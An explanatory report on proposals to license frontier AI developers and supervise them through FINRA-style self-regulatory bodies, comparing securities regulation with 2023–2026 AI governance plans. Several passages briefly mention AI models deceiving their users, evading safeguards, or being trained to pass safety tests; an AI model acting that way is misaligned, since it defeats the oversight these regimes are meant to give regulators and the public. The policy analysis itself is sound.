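# Licensing frontier AI developers and reviewing their fitness through supervised self-regulatory bodies

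## What licenses, fitness reviews and self-regulatory bodies are

A license is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license doctors, banks and taxi drivers, and the licensing authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Some US lawmakers and policy researchers want similar licenses for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing advanced models, and *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) set out how such a license might work. Fuller versions of the idea would also require a company to keep showing that it is fit to hold its license, and to answer day to day to a body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises.

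Much of the vocabulary comes from US securities regulation. In 1938, Congress first provided for an industry body to police stockbrokers, and the law that developed from that decision illustrates most of how licenses, fitness reviews and self-regulatory bodies work.

### One test for four kinds of duty

The name a law gives a permission is a poor guide to its force. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US federal agencies act, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and memberships, so long as they are a form of permission. A more useful test is what the authority can do when it is dissatisfied.

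A regulator can do rather little under a disclosure duty. If a law requires a chemical company to publish its safety plan, for example, an official can penalize the company if the plan is false or missing, but she cannot close the plant just because she thinks the plan is reckless.

Registration adds an entry to an official list. The registrar can delay the entry until the form is complete, but in a plain registration scheme does not judge the applicant's quality. A certifier does judge quality, attesting that a product, process or person meets a standard and withholding the certificate if not satisfied. A refrigerator maker that fails to earn a voluntary efficiency label can still sell the refrigerator. If a law forbids sales without the label, and an authority decides who gets it, the certificate becomes a license.

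Registration can also amount to a license, judged by what the authority can do when it is dissatisfied. US brokerage firms are the standard example. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a firm may not trade securities for customers across state lines unless it has registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The SEC has 45 days to grant the application or open proceedings on whether to deny it, and it must deny it if the firm does not meet the statutory requirements. Later it can censure the firm, restrict its business, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration.

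AI proposals mix the terms in the same way. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers "register with a government body", which then requires them to follow certain practices. Readers of an AI bill should therefore check whether it grants the power to refuse or withdraw permission, whatever its title.

### What the license attaches to

Every license has a licensed unit, which is the thing the license applies to. It can be a person, as with a driver's license, which remains valid when the driver changes cars. It can be a firm, as with a bank, whose charter covers the whole institution and remains in force when managers leave. It can be a model, meaning a product or design. A drug regulator, for example, approves a particular medicine, and the manufacturer needs a new approval for the next one. It can also be an activity. A building permit covers one construction job at one address,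 and the builder needs another permit to build another house.

The choice of what to license matters most when something goes wrong. If a regulator withdraws a medicine, the manufacturer can still sell its other products, but a bank that loses its charter can no longer operate. A regime can also cover both a firm and its staff. In the US, a brokerage must register, and the people who work there must meet standards of training and competence, which can include passing examinations.

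Smith identified three stages at which AI could be licensed: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model, and deploying it to users. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third before releasing it. A legislature could instead require a single license before development begins, with duties that continue through training and release.

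### Fitness, and why approval goes stale

Fitness is the honesty, competence, resources and record that a regulator requires of a license holder and of those who run it. Statutes make this vague-sounding idea workable by listing grounds for refusal. For brokerages, the U.S. Code lets the industry's regulatory body reject a firm, or admit it on conditions, if the firm falls short on financial responsibility or operational capability, or if its people lack the required training, experience or competence. The body may also refuse a firm for having broken "just and equitable principles of trade," but only if there is a reasonable likelihood that it will do so again.

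A forecast made on the day of application becomes less reliable as the firm changes. For example, a brokerage might win approval in January 2023, when its two founders own it and have clean records, it sells mutual funds to retirees, and it has plenty of capital. By 2026 the founders have sold it to a holding company whose chairman left his last firm under suspicion of misconduct. Half the revenue now comes from complex options, which the compliance staff have never handled, and a year of heavy losses has used up most of the capital. Nobody lied on the application, but the owners, business and finances that the regulator approved have all changed.

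Ordinary enforcement usually begins only after a violation, so it may come too late when a license holder changes in ways that aren't violations, such as selling shares or adding a product line. Regulators therefore use two other tools. A supplemental filing is a report that the license holder must submit when facts in its earlier filings change. A continuing fitness review checks, on a schedule or after a particular event, whether the holder still meets the conditions of its license.

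US securities law includes several parts of such a system. The SEC, or an industry body acting at its direction, must inspect a new brokerage within six months of its registration, though the SEC may delay the inspection for a class of firms by up to six more months. The U.S. Code lets the SEC consider misconduct from before a firm entered the business, as well as after, when deciding whether to revoke its registration. The industry body can suspend a member immediately, with a prompt hearing to follow, if financial or operating difficulties make it unsafe to let the firm continue. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body for brokerages, has rules for reviewing existing members as well as applicants. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-23* (2018) sought comment on a proposal to rewrite those rules under the heading "New and Continuing Membership".

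A regulator's knowledge of an AI model can become out of date after the model is approved, even if nobody alters it. Smith observed in early 2024 that leading developers were still discovering safety problems and unexpected capabilities in models they had already trained and released. He wanted licenses to depend on evaluations at regular intervals during training and again before deployment, and on continued testing afterwards.

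### From statute to member firm

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, usually industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The supervising agency approves the SRO's rules, reviews its decisions and can sanction it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the key features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervisor with authority to direct or veto the body's actions. Thomas advocates the model for AI, but his description fits the older cases. Congress has used SROs for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

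In FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), the organization describes itself as a private, not-for-profit membership body that is not part of the government, with a budget that comes mainly from fees. Its power over brokerages comes down a chain of delegation:

- Congress passes a statute, which sets the purposes and the limits.
- The SEC administers the statute. It may register an industry association as an SRO only after determining that the association can enforce the law against its own members, charges them fairly and has a fair disciplinary procedure.
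- FINRA, once registered, writes detailed rules, examines firms and punishes violations.
- The member firm obeys those rules and supervises its own employees. A firm that fails to supervise them reasonably can lose its registration over what they did.

The system depends on compulsory membership. The SEC's order registering a new brokerage takes effect only when the firm joins an SRO, and most brokerages cannot lawfully trade without belonging to a registered securities association. A firm that deals only on an exchange of which it is a member can rely on that membership instead. A brokerage that objects to FINRA's rules therefore cannot resign and continue trading as before.

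A rule passes down this chain in stages. For example, FINRA decided to tighten Rule 3240, which restricts brokers from borrowing money from their customers or lending to them. FINRA staff usually consult advisory committees and then put a proposal to the board. If the board approves it, the staff file it with the SEC, sometimes after seeking public comment themselves. According to the SEC, FINRA filed the Rule 3240 changes on January 2, 2024. They appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 22, and the public had until February 12 to comment.

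Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC then has 45 days from publication to approve the proposal, disapprove it or open proceedings. For Rule 3240, that deadline was March 7. Extensions and proceedings can stretch the total to 240 days, which would have ended on September 18. The SEC must approve a rule if it finds the rule consistent with the statute, and disapprove it otherwise. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the rule counts as approved, so a slow or understaffed supervisor ends up letting rules through. After an approval, FINRA issues a notice to its members with the rule's text and effective date.

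A disciplinary case starts at the firm and moves up. Suppose a broker at a small firm secretly borrows $40,000 from a customer who is not a relative, and FINRA's examiners find the transfer. FINRA must bring specific charges, give the broker a chance to defend himself and keep a record. If it rules against him, its decision must state what he did, which rule he broke and the reasons for the penalty. The penalty could be a fine, a suspension or a bar from working for any member firm.

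FINRA then has to notify the SEC. The broker has thirty days to ask the SEC for a review, and the SEC can also take up the case on its own initiative. The SEC decides for itself whether the broker did what FINRA found, whether that conduct broke the rule, and whether FINRA applied the rule in keeping with the purposes of the statute. If any answer is no, the SEC sets the penalty aside. It can also reduce a penalty that it finds "excessive or oppressive". The penalty remains in force during an appeal unless the SEC orders a stay or the SRO's own rules provide for one. A broker who loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

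### What separates an SRO from its neighbors

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) has more power over its members than a trade association does, though people often confuse the two and members fund both. A trade association exists to serve its members. A company that dislikes its code of conduct can leave, and the association's strongest sanction is expulsion, after which the company can keep trading, whereas expulsion from an SRO can put a company out of business. The U.S. Code also bars securities SROs from having rules designed to fix commissions or minimum profits, even though members might benefit from them.

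The governance differs too. FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) describes a board with a majority of public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage. It also says that the SEC regularly examines FINRA. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry. An SRO that fails to enforce its rules without a reasonable excuse can lose its registration, and the SEC can remove its officers. These safeguards don't rule out capture by the industry, but they put someone outside the industry in a position to act on it.

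A paid auditor is further from government power than a self-regulatory body such as FINRA. The company being audited usually hires the auditor, who gives an opinion but cannot fine the company or shut it down. A bad opinion may frighten lenders or prompt a regulator to act, but the company may look for a more agreeable auditor the next year. FINRA is also funded by the firms it examines, so funding is not the whole difference. In most cases, a brokerage has no rival body it can switch to.

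Under self-certification, a manufacturer's own engineers test its product and declare that it meets the legal standard. The regulator relies on that declaration, without an outside examination, unless it has reason to investigate. The engineers may know the product better than any inspector would, but they work for a company that wants to ship it and may have promised customers a delivery date.

### Where AI stands in the United States

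No US federal law requires a license to develop a frontier model. The closest thing to a federal review is the voluntary process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot use the framework to block a release, whatever the tests show. Congress could still require a license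 by statute, and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged. Those powers can be considerable. Thomas, who is among those proposing a FINRA-style body for AI, recounts that after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

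## Whether to license the developer, the model or the use

Current proposals for licensing AI developers grew out of a debate that began in Congress in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was one of the first to ask for licensing. He called for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made a similar request, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Altman's "effort" could mean a company, a training run or a finished model, and much of the later argument has been about which of these the law should license.

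### Licenses to deploy and licenses to develop

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues examined the options in more detail. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. They observed that fines punish a company after it has broken the rules, whereas a license lets a regulator check beforehand. Under a license to deploy, a developer could release a new frontier model widely only after showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.

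That leaves a gap, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it to the public. Thieves may copy it, or the company may use it internally. Early in 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that a license to develop might be a useful addition. It could require a company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The US already controls some other research this way. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

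In a footnote, the group said that either kind of license could apply to the activity or to the entity. The choice matters between projects. Suppose a developer's security team resigns a month after the company finishes training a model. If the license covered only that training run, the regulator might not hear about the resignations until the company applied to train its next model. If the license covered the company, adequate security could be a continuing condition, and the resignations might put the company in breach at once.

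Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and only where other regulation looked inadequate. They did not want to license the models of 2023 because they thought the burden could exceed the risk.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes it as requiring developers to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. An oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license. Most of these conditions concern how a company runs itself, although the company would have to test each model separately.

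### Approval in stages

The plan in *Certified Safe* makes the model the licensed unit. It borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of airplane, and it imagines a Federal AI Administration doing the same for any model whose training would take more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The developer would need the regulator's approval to move from each stage to the next:

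1. While it is still forming ideas for the model, the company consults the regulator informally and reports how much computing it plans to use. Most projects below the threshold leave the process here.
2. Before training, the company applies for authorization. It describes the model and the training schedule, predicts how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints, and sets out its safety measures and the security of its data centers.
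3. During training, the regulator compares the model's actual performance with those predictions. A board of experts and officials can pause the run if the model is improving much faster than the company forecast. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to test each one.
4. After training, the company runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets every requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments.
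5. Once the model is on the market, the company keeps testing it, reports incidents and admits inspectors. The regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate, or fine the company.

The certificate would permit deployment only under the conditions written into it. A company approved to let trusted employees use a model internally, for example, could not put that model on a public website.

The requirements in stage three are the hardest part to write. FAA rules are precise enough to set the minimum gradient at which a two-engine airplane must be able to climb once it is 400 feet above the runway, and to require emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. In 2024 nobody could write an equally precise rule about a model deceiving its users, or design a test that reliably showed whether it would. *Certified Safe* acknowledges both problems and recommends starting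 work on them before any approval regime begins.

### Objections to licensing

A license keeps competitors out, which benefits whoever already holds one. The Brookings article is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In his experience, commercial licenses had come to protect the businesses that held them. The government originally expected broadcasters to serve competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but over the years the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. He thought AI licenses would likewise enrich the largest developers.

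Supporters of licensing have mostly replied by proposing to reduce the cost for smaller companies. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for developers with fewer resources. The threshold in *Certified Safe* would spare most small firms, and fees from regulated companies could help the rest. But subsidies don't reduce political influence, which is how the broadcasters escaped their obligations. *Certified Safe* also notes that firms that have been through the process many times are likely to get faster approvals and face lighter demands for evidence, an advantage that subsidies wouldn't remove.

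A broadcaster's spectrum license has to exclude rivals because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other. An AI regulator could instead license every company that met its standards. The barrier to entry would then be the cost of meeting them, which might still be high.

The former chairman also doubted that licensing could work for software that anyone can copy. During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. He expected "pirate AI" as well, because developers had already released many capable models for free, and users could modify them without asking anyone.

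Licensing proposals target frontier models, which are much harder to develop without a license than smaller ones. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million, and spending that much is difficult to hide. A license to deploy could also cover a developer's decision to publish a frontier model's weights, since Anderljung and colleagues count open release as deployment, but it could not recall copies already in circulation.

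This reply becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by the 10^26 threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. A regulator would then want both to raise the threshold, to avoid supervising everyone who owned a few chips, and to lower it, because dangerous models would need less computing. Several tiers of scrutiny and a power to adjust the threshold might help, but *Certified Safe* treats the problem as unsolved.

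Rules can also become fixed too early. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulating while experts were still learning what the models could do risked "ossification", and they recommended that people with technical knowledge update the rules regularly. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator begin with broad principles and make them more specific as it gains experience. The regulator could also add special conditions for unusual designs, as the FAA did when it attached 32 to the Airbus A380. But with broad principles, a company may not know what they require until the regulator rules on its application.

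The former FCC chairman wanted to keep the safety standards and the new agency from Altman's proposal and apply them to everyone who provides AI. He offered as a model the FCC's technical standards for devices that emit radio signals, which covered even the toy Tickle Me Elmo. The FCC limited the toy's emissions and left the rest of the design to the manufacturer. But a compulsory certificate is itself a license for the toy. His objection to licensing applies mainly to licenses that only a handful of companies can hold.

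### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should generally target companies, with models and uses in a secondary role. Their argument was about what should bring someone under the law, and they did not call for a license. The law's duties could range from a few disclosures to site licenses and constant inspections like those in the nuclear power industry.

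Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based trigger was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required safety plans and reasonable care from developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a later amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which works through a question step by step before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at math and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell outside the bill's definition. Models that work step by step also do better when they have more computing power and time to answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

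A legislature would have to decide whether the count includes the computing used to produce artificial training data, or the computing lost when a run fails and has to restart. If a model goes on learning after its release, the total might keep growing. A law could avoid counting by covering any model with dangerous capabilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

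Some risks have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems, or it might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. Model-based rules also have to specify when an altered model counts as a new one. This is awkward because developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a company could instead report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or deploying, and also report any major decision it made in between.

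They were also wary of regulating uses. A business that buys an AI system can rarely tell whether the system learned to deceive people during training, so rules for users come too late for some of the worst risks. Such rules can also apply very widely. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. HB 1709 did not create a license, but if it had, the employer would also have had to wait for permission.

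Ball and Ramakrishnan compared banks with drug companies to support their own approach. A manufacturer's later conduct does not usually make a medicine that has left the factory more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve the medicine itself. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators watch the bank. An AI service used by millions of people is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and block new attacks.

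Their sample trigger covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only work on broadly capable models. They mentioned several variations, such as counting only spending on computing. A law could also regulate a whole company if it trained a single model with 10^26 operations. They regarded this approach as a sensible intermediate step.

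Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted two weaknesses. First, a developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each below the limit. They answered that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. Second, companies well behind the frontier could produce dangerous models. If the ability to help make a biological weapon became cheap and common, a law aimed at big spenders would miss most of the people who had it. They conceded that they had no very good answer to this beyond strengthening society's defenses and continuing to watch the leading firms.

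The case against compute thresholds is stronger than the case for a spending threshold. Spending, like compute, is only a proxy for danger. A spending threshold would presumably have covered o1-mini because OpenAI spends so much on everything else, but an efficient newcomer with an equally capable model could still fall below it.

### Supervision and opt-in certification

A trigger determines whom a regulator oversees, but not how. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* recommends supervising developers somewhat as governments supervise banks. A legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings without first suspecting a violation. They might begin by sharing one developer's good safety practices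 with others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

Supervision on these terms amounts to a license. Its main advantage is that officials can adapt to what they learn without waiting for new rules, which largely answers the worry that regulation will become rigid.

The drawback is that supervisors have a great deal of discretion. Wills acknowledges that they may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or hold back useful products. They may also defer too much to an industry that can offer them far higher salaries. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government. Supervisors who depend on the companies to explain the technology will find it harder to challenge them. The confidential information that supervisors collect would also attract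 hackers.

Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims generally could not recover their losses from the developer.

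The certificate would not be a license, because developers could decline to join and carry on as before. Its appeal would depend on how much they feared being sued. A company would gain little from joining if it expected courts to blame the criminal rather than the developer, but it might feel it had to join if it faced billions of dollars in claims.

Ball wanted several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, because nobody yet knew which approach would work best. Unlike most brokerages, an AI developer under this plan could choose its overseer, and it might choose the most lenient. Ball recognized this risk of a "race to the bottom" and included safeguards against it. The government would have to be willing to withdraw a lax certifier's authorization, even if the industry liked that certifier.

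### Three companies and two thresholds

To compare triggers for licensing, suppose one bill covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a rival bill covers any AI developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The three companies below are invented.

| Company | Operations to train its largest model | Annual revenue | Annual spending on frontier AI research | Covered by the compute rule? | Covered by the revenue rule? |
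|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 4 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Pelican | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $1.4 billion | Yes | No |
| Dunmore | 3 × 10^25 | $800 million | $300 million | No | Yes |

Both rules cover Northgate, which runs a popular chatbot. Pelican, a startup funded by investors, has trained a model half as large as Northgate's by this measure, but the revenue rule doesn't cover it because it has hardly any customers. The revenue rule does cover Dunmore, which sells accounting software and has built a modest model to answer bookkeeping questions, although that model probably poses little danger.

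The compute rule can also fail to cover a dangerous model. Suppose Dunmore's engineers adopt the methods behind o1-mini, and the small model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rule still wouldn't apply, because the model remains below 10^26 operations.

A law would cover only Northgate if it required both conditions, and all three if it required either one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger would cover Northgate and Pelican but not Dunmore, which looks like the best result as long as Dunmore does only bookkeeping.

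Each rule can also be avoided in a different way. Pelican could have escaped the compute rule by moving work out of the training run. It might have used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to have an older model write training material, and then 9 × 10^25 to train the new model on it. The total would still be 2 × 10^26, but if the law ignored the compute used to produce data, the new model would be 10 percent below the threshold. Legislators could close this gap by counting that compute too, but they would then have to decide how to divide it among models trained on the same material.

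Northgate could try to escape the revenue rule by moving its laboratory into a new company, Northgate Research, which would earn $400 million a year by licensing models to the original firm. Northgate Research would develop frontier models but fall below the revenue limit, while the original firm would earn billions but no longer develop models. The obvious remedy is to combine the revenue of companies under common control, a test that banking regulators already use. This would bring Northgate back under the law, but it would not cover Pelican, whose revenue is still below the limit.

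## The 2026 proposals for a self-regulatory body and the rival bills

In 2026, several of the largest AI developers published plans for their own regulation. Google and the head of its AI laboratory wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA, while OpenAI and Anthropic proposed a larger role for a government agency. Members of Congress introduced their own bills. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December.

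Anthropic and OpenAI had a practical reason to want settled rules. Both thought the government's recent restrictions on their models were excessive given the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A standing regulator would at least tell developers in advance what they had to do.

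### A FINRA for AI

The main argument for a self-regulatory body is that it would keep competition from discouraging safety work. Thomas argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026) that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers to less careful rivals. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might violate antitrust law. If Congress required every frontier developer to join one body, the same rules would bind them all, and the statute could protect their cooperation from antitrust suits.

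Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June with a plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one that took 10^26 operations to train. Google considers this a crude measure and wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

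Industry would fund the FARO, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives, in proportions Google did not specify. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee it. Google compares the arrangement to FINRA and the American Medical Association. The second comparison is odd because doctors can practice without joining the association.

Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Independent auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed the framework. Google calls these "procedural" audits, and they could miss inadequate tests. For example, if a framework promises to ask each new model 50 questions about making nerve agents, an auditor could confirm that the engineers asked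 all 50 without noticing that the questions were too easy to reveal anything. Google expects substantive audits to follow once the FARO has adopted technical standards.

The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the report was final. The auditors would then send the report to the FARO in confidence. These protections would keep trade secrets safe but would also make it easier for a company to leave something out. Google wants the FARO to enforce its standards but proposes no fine, suspension or other penalty for a company that fails to meet them.

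In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis put more weight on testing the models. His standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and treat any model that scored high enough as "Frontier-class". The rules could apply to foreign models and to models with public weights. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted independent members to hold a majority and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

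At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which would amount to a license to deploy.

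Hassabis proposed updating the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. The body would eventually write some of them without the developers' help, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. After releasing a model, developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. A model that failed the compulsory tests would stay off the US market, but Hassabis did not propose a penalty for the company that built it.

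Within days, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The sources said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. AI companies would help set the standards, along with Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking. Bloomberg could not establish how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. It also did not report who would have to join or what would happen to a company that failed.

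Thomas tried to fill such gaps with a more detailed design, published at the end of July. Every developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join the self-regulatory body. The supervising agency would control that threshold, since existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. The agency could also designate a company that had plainly arranged its affairs to avoid joining.

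Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In April, Thomas wanted every member company to have a board seat. By July, he preferred to let the companies elect their representatives, partly to make it harder for any one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

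A levy on the companies that supply computing power would fund the body. If they sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million. The body could hire 100 engineers at $1 million each, Thomas's estimate of what good ones cost, and have half the money left. He expects a levy to give each developer less influence over the budget than direct fees would. The difference may be smaller than he expects, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI.

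Under Thomas's design, a model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if its developer planned to use it only internally. The body's staff would also audit how companies select data, train models and monitor them after release. When they found a possible violation, they would first try to get the company to fix it. A company that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

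The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave substantial fines and the suspension of released models to the supervising agency. In April, Thomas had also proposed, for extreme cases, barring a company from operating, but he did not repeat that idea in July.

### Disputes over the FINRA model

Hassabis's essay won support from some of his competitors. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the essay and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred its proposal to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

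Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with volunteers. But he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Hassabis gave no date for the change and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the companies on the board had a say in that decision, they could keep the system voluntary for years.

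Other critics doubted that a body funded by AI companies would be strict with them, citing complaints that FINRA is lenient with large brokerages. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency collect fees from the industry, pay market salaries and write rules quickly, as a self-regulatory body can. But he argues that Congress has never given a regulator all of these powers together, and that it won't let civil servants earn $1 million a year.

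Leadership turnover at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, lends some support to Thomas's argument. Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. But a self-regulatory body would also need a competent supervisor, partly because the Constitution limits the power that Congress can give to a private organization. Thomas would build that supervisor out of CAISI.

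Foreign models are a problem for any US regulator. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American systems. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the self-regulatory body had certified it. If the model's weights were public, the supervising agency could test it at public expense and add it to a registry of approved models. A business that deployed the model would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas expects these rules to cover most business use but admits that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model.

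### Giving the job to a government agency

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, released on June 2, 2026, would have CAISI test the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release.

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model unchanged even if CAISI found that it could write working attacks on hospital computers. The developer would first have to disclose the finding and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation. FINRA's rules likewise take effect if the SEC doesn't act in time, but the SEC can reject a rule before its deadline, whereas CAISI could not block a release.

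OpenAI proposes that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would also examine what pre-release tests might miss, such as how a company uses its models internally. Their first priorities would include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules but does not specify the penalties.

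CAISI's inability to block a release is a central issue in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an FAA-like agency that could block a model's release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) was more tentative in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It argued that governments should ultimately be able to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offered lawmakers several options and suggested that they could start with a lighter one. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

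Of the three hypothetical companies compared earlier, these rules would cover Northgate, which has a popular chatbot, and Pelican, the startup with few customers. Dunmore, the accounting software company, trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations and earns $800 million a year, so whether the rules cover it would depend on how much of that revenue counts as coming from AI.

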